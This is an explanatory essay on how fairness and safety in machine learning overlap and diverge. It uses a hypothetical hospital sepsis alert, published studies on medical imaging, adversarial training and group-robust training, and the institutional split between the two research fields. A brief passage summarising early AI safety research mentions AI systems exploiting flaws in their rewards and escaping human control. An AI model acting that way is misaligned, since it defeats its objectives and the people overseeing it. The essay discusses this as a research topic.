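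In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that fairness researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, without really choosing it. Researchers measured the gap between groups because it was easy to measure, then built methods to shrink it. Few philosophers are strict egalitarians. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, and other theories of justice reject equality as the goal.

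These theories differ on which system the hospital should choose. A strict egalitarian would choose System A. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would choose System B because it misses 15 cases in its worse-served group, while System A misses 40 in each group. A sufficientarian wants everyone to have enough. If "enough" means that the alert catches at least 80 percent of cases in each group, only System B qualifies.

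Fairness also includes what a decision expresses about people. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closure denied the pools to Black and white residents alike. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the case to show that identical treatment can still stigmatise the group that asked for equality.

The objection is partly right. The number of patients an alert misses matters on any reasonable theory of justice, so fairness in the broad sense overlaps with safety. But the hospital cannot use a parity test to find out how many patients the alert misses, and most fairness toolkits and hiring audits provide parity tests. The broader theories would not have revealed the weakness in System C either. It missed few patients in both groups, so a prioritarian and a sufficientarian would both have approved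 of it. Somebody had to test it on altered data to discover that it depended on the laboratory's units.

### Equality by making some people worse off

Suppose the hospital buys System B and its developers try to close the gap. They cannot reduce missed cases in group 2 below 15 without an unacceptable number of false alarms. They can still equalise the miss rates by what philosophers call *levelling down*, which here means raising the alert threshold for group 1 until the alert misses 15 patients there too. Total missed cases then rise from 20 to 30 and expected avoidable deaths from two to three, while nobody in group 2 is better off.

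Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same choice in an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and catches a smaller share of future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but some of those patients will then have cancers that nobody finds in time.

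Developers rarely set out to do this. A parity criterion requires only that the two groups' rates match, so it can be met at any rate from 0 to 100 percent. Developers need a second rule for choosing among these solutions, and they usually choose the one that keeps accuracy as high as possible. Changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly when the model was unsure about it. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change uncertain decisions in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions about which the model was more confident, which would reduce accuracy further. A 2017 proof showed that moving both groups is optimal when a model's confidence scores match its actual rate of correct answers in every group.

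To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they used a standard census dataset and enforced three criteria in turn. They also let the model be more complex than in the original example so that it could distinguish between the groups. Each time, the toolkit raised the rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360, on German credit data, showed the same pattern. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite image recognition research in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of cases found in every group.

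These tests show that common software can close a gap by lowering one group's results, but not how often deployed products do so. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the drops are not necessarily the levelling down they object to, which is a loss for one group that is not needed to help another. In the hospital, a nurse has time for only so many alerts, so fewer alerts for group 1 may be justified if they give her more time for group 2. Standard fairness reports do not help to settle the matter because they usually combine the two groups' rates into a single gap. A reader can see that the gap has shrunk but cannot tell who gained or lost.

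Levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a lawsuit over same-sex marriage stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a temporary step towards extending the right to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for the customers it serves best, to put commercial pressure on a company to improve it for the rest. This would be hard to defend for a sepsis alert, because patients would die while the company decided whether to improve the model.

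Their own proposal is to set a minimum for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. For the share of septic patients an alert catches, it has the form

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) ≥ r, for every group a

where r is the lowest acceptable share. With r = 0.8, System B passes, at 0.95 and 0.85, and System A fails, at 0.6. System C passes until the laboratory changes its units and then fails, at 0.5, provided the hospital is still measuring. Lowering the results of group 1 would do nothing to help an alert meet this condition.

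In a demonstration on the census data, a minimum rate raised the share of women who received a positive decision to the level of men without lowering the share for men. The usual parity method had lowered the men's share. The curves behind the main comparison came from the data used to fit the model, because new data would have made them harder to read. They therefore illustrate the method but do not show how well it would work in use. The approach also generally loses more accuracy for the same degree of equality, which for the hospital would probably mean more false alarms. Somebody also has to choose r, and in doing so decide how much harm is acceptable.

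### Safe, robust and unjust

Two systems can also be equally safe but not equally fair, because expected harm is a total and does not depend on who suffers the harm. System C at first missed 8 patients in each group. A hypothetical System D misses none in group 1 and 16 in group 2. Both systems miss 16 patients in total, and both have an expected 1.6 avoidable deaths. A hospital that looked only at expected harm would have no reason to prefer System C, even though group 2 bears all the risk under System D.

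A system can also be unjust without injuring anyone or malfunctioning. Suppose the hospital uses a program to book routine check-ups. Patients with private insurance get an appointment this week at a time of their choice, and patients with public insurance get whatever is left next month. Doctors have confirmed that the wait does no medical harm. The program copes with missing data, busy seasons and attempts to tamper with it. Engineers could test it without finding a fault, because it meets the hospital's requirement, R in Zave and Jackson's formula, and the injustice lies in that requirement.

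Validation would not reveal this kind of problem in hiring either. Consider a company where women leave sooner than men because their colleagues harass them. A model trained on its personnel records predicts that female applicants will leave sooner and rejects most of them. Its predictions stay accurate as long as the harassment continues. The model would pass an audit of validity alone but fail a check of the four-fifths rule, while the hiring lottery would do the reverse.

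These systems are arguably unsafe, since humiliation and lost opportunities might count as unacceptable harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues do treat stigma as an injury. A hospital could add such harms to its calculation of H, and it would then probably rate the booking program as less safe. But H would still be a total, so the hospital would have to compare the groups separately to learn that patients with public insurance were doing all the waiting.

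## When do unfairness and unreliability have the same cause?

Unfairness and unreliability have the same cause when a system fails on one kind of case and one social group has more of those cases than another. The sepsis alert in the invented hospital relies heavily on a fast pulse, so it does badly for patients whose beta-blockers slow their hearts. Suppose it catches half of sepsis cases among patients who take these drugs and 85 percent among everyone else. If 40 percent of septic patients over 70 take them, but only 5 percent of those under 50, the alert will catch 71 percent of cases in the older group and 83 percent in the younger. A fairness auditor who found the gap between age groups and an engineer who found that the alert isn't robust to slow pulses would have found the same fault.

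### Failures hidden in an average

Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

a = w·a_sub + (1 − w)·a_rest

Here w is a subgroup's share of all cases, a_sub is the accuracy on that subgroup, and a_rest is the accuracy on everything else. A model might read 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which are of an unusual kind, and get 25 of those 50 and 925 of the other 950 right. Its developers could truthfully report 95 percent accuracy, although the model is right only half the time on the unusual kind. At 95 percent overall, a subgroup with 50 percent accuracy could make up as much as a tenth of all cases, if the model made no errors on the rest.

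The average also gives developers little reason to improve accuracy on the subgroup. Ten more correct answers raise overall accuracy to 96 percent whichever group they come from, and that improvement is often easier to make among the 950 ordinary cases.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a dangerous example in a model for detecting pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out.

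| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Doctors had already treated 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set with a drain, so the model's overall score mostly reflected how well it found treated patients. The model was weakest on untreated patients, who needed it most because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

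Some hidden subgroups are rare or hard to see. Another model in the same study caught 98 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90 percent of the subtle ones, though the test included just 38 of those. A model that sorted bone X-rays into normal and abnormal did poorly on worn joints, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered this gap unlikely to affect patients because the finding is rarely urgent.

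An audit by race, sex and age can overlook all of these weaknesses. If untreated cases are equally common among men and women, the pneumothorax model may have the same miss rate for both. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes audits that rely on recorded attributes because they cannot reveal a weakness tied to an unrecorded feature of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly warns that the information available to developers does not always match the failures that matter to patients. The problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described in 2019 is therefore still open, and a fairness audit will find a hidden weakness only if it affects some recorded groups more than others.

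### The wrong target

A system can also fail one group because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

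The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. The software therefore tended to give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, even though it did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

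The researchers' test for bias asks whether patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score have nearly equal costs the next year, but their health clearly differs. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An engineer who checked the cost predictions for accuracy might have approved the software, and so might a fairness auditor who compared them by race. To find the error, either would have had to ask whether cost was the right target.

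This one design error made the score an invalid measure of need and biased it against Black patients. An invalid measure is not always racially biased, though. Suppose some patients had spent less only because they lived far from a clinic, and this was equally common in both groups. The programme would still have selected the wrong people, but without a racial gap.

Correcting the target can make such a product both fairer and more useful. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to a summary by NIHCM, a US health care foundation, changing the model to include a prediction of chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84 percent.

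*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses the same case to test whether developers could catch a biased target early. Its method compared three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patient records, 3 percent of those available. The paper reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target. The method can choose only among outcomes that somebody has recorded, so it would not help a company that has only billing data.

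### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group does worst:

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ is again the penalty for a wrong answer, and E_g is the average over cases in group g. If the groups are men and women, this is a fairness objective. Like a minimum rate for every group, it never rewards closing the gap merely by making results worse for the better-off group.

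The same objective is also a guarantee of robustness. Suppose the mix of cases changes, so that each group g now makes up a share q_g of the total. If L_g is the loss in group g, the new average loss cannot exceed the largest group loss:

Σ_g q_g L_g ≤ max_g L_g

If the unusual X-rays in the earlier example grew from 5 percent of cases to half of them, overall accuracy would fall from 95 to 74 percent. A model with at least 90 percent accuracy in every group would stay at or above 90 percent overall, however the mix of groups changed. This guarantee covers only groups the developers listed, and only while the cases within each group stay the same, so it would not protect the hospital if a laboratory changed its units.

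Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually pointed to the right answer. In the bird photographs, for example, most water birds appeared in front of water, so a model could do well on average by using the background. The table gives percent accuracy on new test cases.

| Task | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
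|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a water bird or a land bird? | Water birds on land | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Is this celebrity's hair blond or dark? | Blond men | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Sentences that follow despite containing a word such as "never" | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The method is the same for the hair task, where the groups involve gender, and the bird task, where they have nothing to do with people. It raised the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 47 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by one to four points.

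Besides changing the objective, the researchers had to stop training early or penalise large values of θ, so that the model could no longer memorise the rare cases. Without these limits, a large neural network can fit almost every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing for the new objective to reduce. On the hair task, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent under the new objective when they trained the model to convergence in the usual way.

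The method also requires a group label for every training example. In the invented hospital, the developers would have to know that beta-blockers matter and record which patients take them. Later methods need fewer of these labels. Some give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, and others retrain only the network's last layer. But according to *Beyond Metadata*, these methods typically leave open how developers should find the relevant groups when records are incomplete.

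The result from the sentence task is weak evidence about current chatbots. The task used BERT, an early language model, which only had to choose between three answers, and the researchers could list the groups in advance. A chatbot writes free text on any subject, and it is much harder to decide in advance how to group its users or questions.

### Fairness at one hospital but not the next

Developers can close a performance gap between groups on their own data, only for it to reappear on data from elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, the rate at which ordinary models missed it differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Worst-group training and other corrective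 methods closed the gap with little loss in AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other places. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally also ranked high elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations they studied of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute such as age or race, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. So for half of the combinations, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would have had little reason to expect it to be among the fairest at another hospital.

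A gap changes whenever a new setting affects one group's errors more than the other's:

change in gap = change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2

In an example from the preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a model trained on images from Stanford declared sick women healthy about as often as sick men, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On images from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a significant gap of 3.2 points. The unfairness arose because the model got worse for both groups, but much more so for women.

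Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when a fairness result should carry over. For equalised odds, it is enough that the inputs x have the same distribution at both sites among people with the same condition y in the same group A:

P(x | y, A, site 1) = P(x | y, A, site 2)

In other words, patients in the same age group with the same diagnosis, such as sick older patients, must look the same in the model's input data at both hospitals. This condition is hard to meet because hospitals can use different equipment, and their typical cases can differ in severity even among patients of the same age with the same diagnosis.

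The researchers tested a model that suggested likely skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from US clinics and performed about equally well across age groups there, with a largest gap of 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. Statistical tests showed that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and that the photographs of similar cases also differed. Correcting for only one of these differences might therefore not restore the near-equal performance seen in the US.

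A gap between groups can also stay the same size while the disadvantaged groups change. In another experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on data from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

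Shortcuts may explain part of the problem. Yang and colleagues found that disease models encode a patient's age, sex and race, even though developers trained them only to diagnose disease. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age when recognising healthy X-rays. This does not prove that the models used the information. But a model that predicts disease partly from age relies on a pattern that may not hold at another hospital, which would make it both unfair and unreliable. Consistent with this, models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest on new data.

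These experiments all predate 2025 and tested image classifiers and hospital risk models, not current language models. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, confirms that performance can drop at new sites. It reports losses of up to 24 percent in specificity, the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a model finds, stayed above 85 percent in most outside tests. The review concerns overall performance, so it does not show how often fairness also fails to transfer.

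### Defences that protect some classes more than others

Making a model more robust can itself create inequality. *Adversarial training* prepares a model for deliberate attacks by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes:

min_f E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each input x, the inner step searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the model's loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the model f to do well on these altered inputs. The formula averages over all cases, so it does not require them to be protected equally.

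In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten equal-sized classes. The table shows error rates in percent.

| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Attacked pictures, ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked pictures, adversarial training | 82.7 | 34.3 |

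Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars. It also gave far less protection against adversarial attacks on cat pictures. The classes were the same size, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain the difference.

Xu and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of an easy class and a hard one. A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose each picture is a single number. The easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class centres on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common, and the classifier only sets a boundary between them. With no attacks, a boundary at −0.34 gives the fewest errors.

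If an attacker can move any number by up to 1 towards the other class, defending against this is like separating classes centred on −1 and +1. The best boundary then moves to 0.24, further into the hard class.

| Errors, in percent | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary boundary | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| No attack, defended boundary | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Attack, ordinary boundary | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
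| Attack, defended boundary | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

The defence reduces the average error rate under attack from 25.3 to 23.0 percent. But attacks on the ordinary classifier succeeded about equally often in both classes, whereas attacks on the defended one succeed more than three times as often in the hard class as in the easy one. Real networks are much more complicated, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment even the easy classes lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

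*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that protection was similarly uneven between classes across many datasets and network designs. Giving more weight to the weaker classes reduced the disparity but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Xu and colleagues proposed training with a limit on how far any class's error may exceed the average, and researchers have since tried many variations. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews this work, treats the disparity as a continuing problem, and offers a way to measure it without retraining or attacking a model.

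These classes are kinds of object, such as cats and dogs, so uneven protection among them is not in itself unfair, but it can still be a safety problem. If a driverless car's software resists attacks on most traffic signs but not on stop signs, it can endanger pedestrians even though its average robustness is high. Xu and colleagues also worry that a future face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups better than others, but their experiments did not test this.

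## Why do safety and fairness have separate research fields and institutions?

Safety and fairness have separate research fields mainly because different people founded them in response to different dangers. Safety engineers worked on dangerous machines and military equipment long before AI was in common use, but in machine learning, "AI safety" usually refers to a younger tradition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI system far more intelligent than people would escape their control. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into five technical problems. A system may cause side effects that nobody told it to avoid, exploit a flaw in its reward, do work too complex for people to check, cause damage while it learns by trial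 and error, or fail under distribution shift. Distribution shift also affects hospital alerts, so this agenda covered some ordinary failures from the start.

Fairness research grew largely out of studies of products already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites work that documented discrimination in face analysis, web search and, in a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, software that selected patients for extra care. Two conferences founded in 2018 gave researchers in the field a place to publish. The field also drew on mathematical work, such as the formula for equalised odds that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016.

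The fields also tend to explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social inequalities that the system repeats. The patient-selection software fits both explanations, because cost was the wrong objective and also reflected unequal care.

### How far apart the fields are

Three studies have measured the divide by counting research papers. They compare safety with AI ethics, which includes privacy, copyright and governance as well as fairness. In Silva and Oduro's count, fairness and discrimination make up 42 percent of ethics papers.

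Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. Next they linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 percent of links stayed within one camp. Their figures fit the formula

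h = (L_SS + L_EE) / (L_SS + L_EE + L_SE)

where L_SS is the number of links between two safety authors, L_EE the number between two ethics authors, and L_SE the number between the camps. If authors chose partners without regard to camp, h would be about 50 percent, so the preference for one's own side is strong.

But the formula leaves out "mixed" authors, whose papers contain keywords from both lists and who make up 51 percent of the authors in the network. The 83.1 percent therefore shows that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, not that most researchers are specialists. The "mixed" label is also rough, because the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation".

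The paper's other evidence for a divide is weaker. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics author pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0 percent. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. With random labels the figure is 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the network's shape rather than the divide.

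Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints from the websites of labs and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas.

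Of the 3,536 papers with an available full text, 95.4 percent scored below 3 on both scales. Of the rest, 72 combined ideas from the two fields without discussing the other side's positions in any depth, 59 combined ideas and also discussed those positions in depth, and 32 engaged with the other field mainly to challenge it. For example, Raji and colleagues argue that fears of losing control of AI assume that the systems work.

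The 95.4 percent includes papers that mention the other field in passing. About 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mention it. The study does not compare these figures with those for other neighbouring fields, and most papers in any specialty probably ignore neighbouring ones. A more informative result is that none of the 59 papers that bridge the fields deals with robustness against errors and attacks, although 20 percent of the disengaged papers do. Cooperation has so far concentrated on questions such as whose values a system should follow.

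Silva and Oduro measured the growth of safety and ethics research by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. The two fields often share conferences, with 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appearing at general conferences on machine learning or language processing.

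The two fields differ more in their evidence. About 94 percent of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Evidence from deployed systems is rare in both fields, appearing in 0.8 percent of safety papers and 4.8 percent of ethics papers. This scarcity may matter more than the difference between the fields to anyone trying to anticipate failures in use.

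Silva and Oduro mainly argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 abstracts they classified as safety research names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their rules assign most research on social bias to ethics, so they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This supports their claim about how researchers frame the subject, though a count of abstracts cannot show why researchers frame it that way.

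### Research that belongs to neither camp

The studies define safety research differently. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Silva and Oduro limit the term to work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class for reliability and explanation. They chose this definition because the companies that build the most advanced models use a similar one to decide which risks require action.

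The choice makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection and compared the two sets of labels. The table shows how the papers in each group were labeled, in percent.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
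| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 44.5 | 18.0 |

The two studies mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but only 27 percent of the papers classified as safety in one are also classified as safety in the other. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on why a sepsis alert fails after a laboratory changes its units would probably be classified as reliability rather than safety or ethics. The rise from 0.5 to 6.4 percent therefore shows little about research on ordinary failures.

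All three studies also depend on the judgment of language models. One way to check it is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and got a kappa of 0.48 with the model for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not independent checks. Their sample also contained only 100 papers that the model had labelled disengaged. If just 4 percent of all the papers with that label were mislabelled, correcting them would nearly double the number of papers outside the group.

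Silva and Oduro compared their model's labels with a second model's. The models agreed well on which papers to consider (kappa 0.89) but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper (0.46). One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. This review could not catch papers that both models mislabeled. The 6.4 percent share is therefore uncertain, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

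### The UK institute drops bias

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that early tests would probably cover: abilities useful to criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government adviser Matt Clifford told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias "a safety risk".

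On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

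In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave several reasons. Over the previous 18 months, AI systems had become much better at tasks relevant to national security. The public expected such a body to deal with serious threats. Other parts of his department were already working on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking whether organisations can trust the AI they adopt.

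The government also denied that much had changed. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". A DSIT spokesperson went further and claimed that bias had never been a priority for the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, which listed biased outputs and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities".

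Critics objected to the loss of those commitments. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address the harms the agency no longer focused on. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that security and transparency reinforce each other rather than compete.

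Kyle's division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it leaves a gap. The 2023 plan proposed testing the most advanced models for bias. The programmes in his letter support safe adoption of AI across the economy and new remedies for discrimination, but neither description mentions such tests. The arrangement also relied on one department, DSIT, doing both kinds of work. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and distribute its functions, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

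### Company frameworks with few limits on discrimination

Companies that develop the most advanced models separate safety from fairness in a similar way. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs if it reaches them. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. If a company with such a framework found that its model treats Black job applicants worse than others, the framework would not require it to act, although discrimination law might.

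Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review them. Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

The thresholds also omit harms other than unfairness. A model that gave equally bad medical advice to every group would not cross a threshold for weapons, hacking or loss of control. One partly convincing defence is that thresholds suit dangers a company can measure in the model before release, while discrimination and bad advice depend more on how customers use it. However, a company can test before release whether its model rates identical CVs differently when the names suggest different ethnic groups.

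### Should the fields stay separate?

Specialists can do safety and fairness work that generalists cannot. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a tester needs expert knowledge of biology and may need access to state secrets. DSIT argued in a 2023 document that this is why only governments can run tests related to national security. A researcher who studies hiring software instead needs access to employers and rejected applicants. Few people can do both jobs well, and each property needs its own tests because a system can have one without the other.

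Separation can also protect the less popular field. Some ethics researchers argue that concern about future catastrophes diverts money and talent from people AI already harms. Some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to implement. If both fields shared a budget, whoever controlled it could cut off funding for one of them. Silva and Oduro criticise AI safety, but they warn against using their results to absorb research on race into that field on its existing terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, accept that a forced merger could weaken independent lines of research.

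A safeguard designed in one field can cause the harm that the other field studies. Silva and Oduro cite papers from 2020 to 2025 that found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models with human values, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present these results as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety research could install such a filter without learning of a known defect. Adversarial training can similarly improve average robustness while protecting some classes much better than others.

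Separate teams can also miss a common cause of the problems they find. If the hospital's fairness auditor and its engineer don't share their findings, the auditor may propose only a different alert threshold for older patients, and nobody corrects the model for everyone who takes beta-blockers.

The case for specialisation is convincing for research but much weaker for decisions about a particular product. A hospital can rely on fairness researchers for one test of an AI alert and on safety engineers for another, but whoever decides whether to switch the alert on needs both sets of results and enough time to check whether fixing one problem has made the other worse.

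## How do engineers list possible failures before release?

Engineers list possible failures by systematically asking how each step or decision in a system could go wrong. This search, done before any harm occurs, is called a *hazard analysis*. Researchers have proposed two established methods in particular for AI. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, engineers look for parts or steps that can fail. In the much newer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for decisions and commands that can be unsafe even when every part works. Neither method was designed to study fairness, but engineers can use either one to record unfair and unsafe failures in one document, so that whoever approves the product can weigh them together.

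### Scoring failures with FMEA

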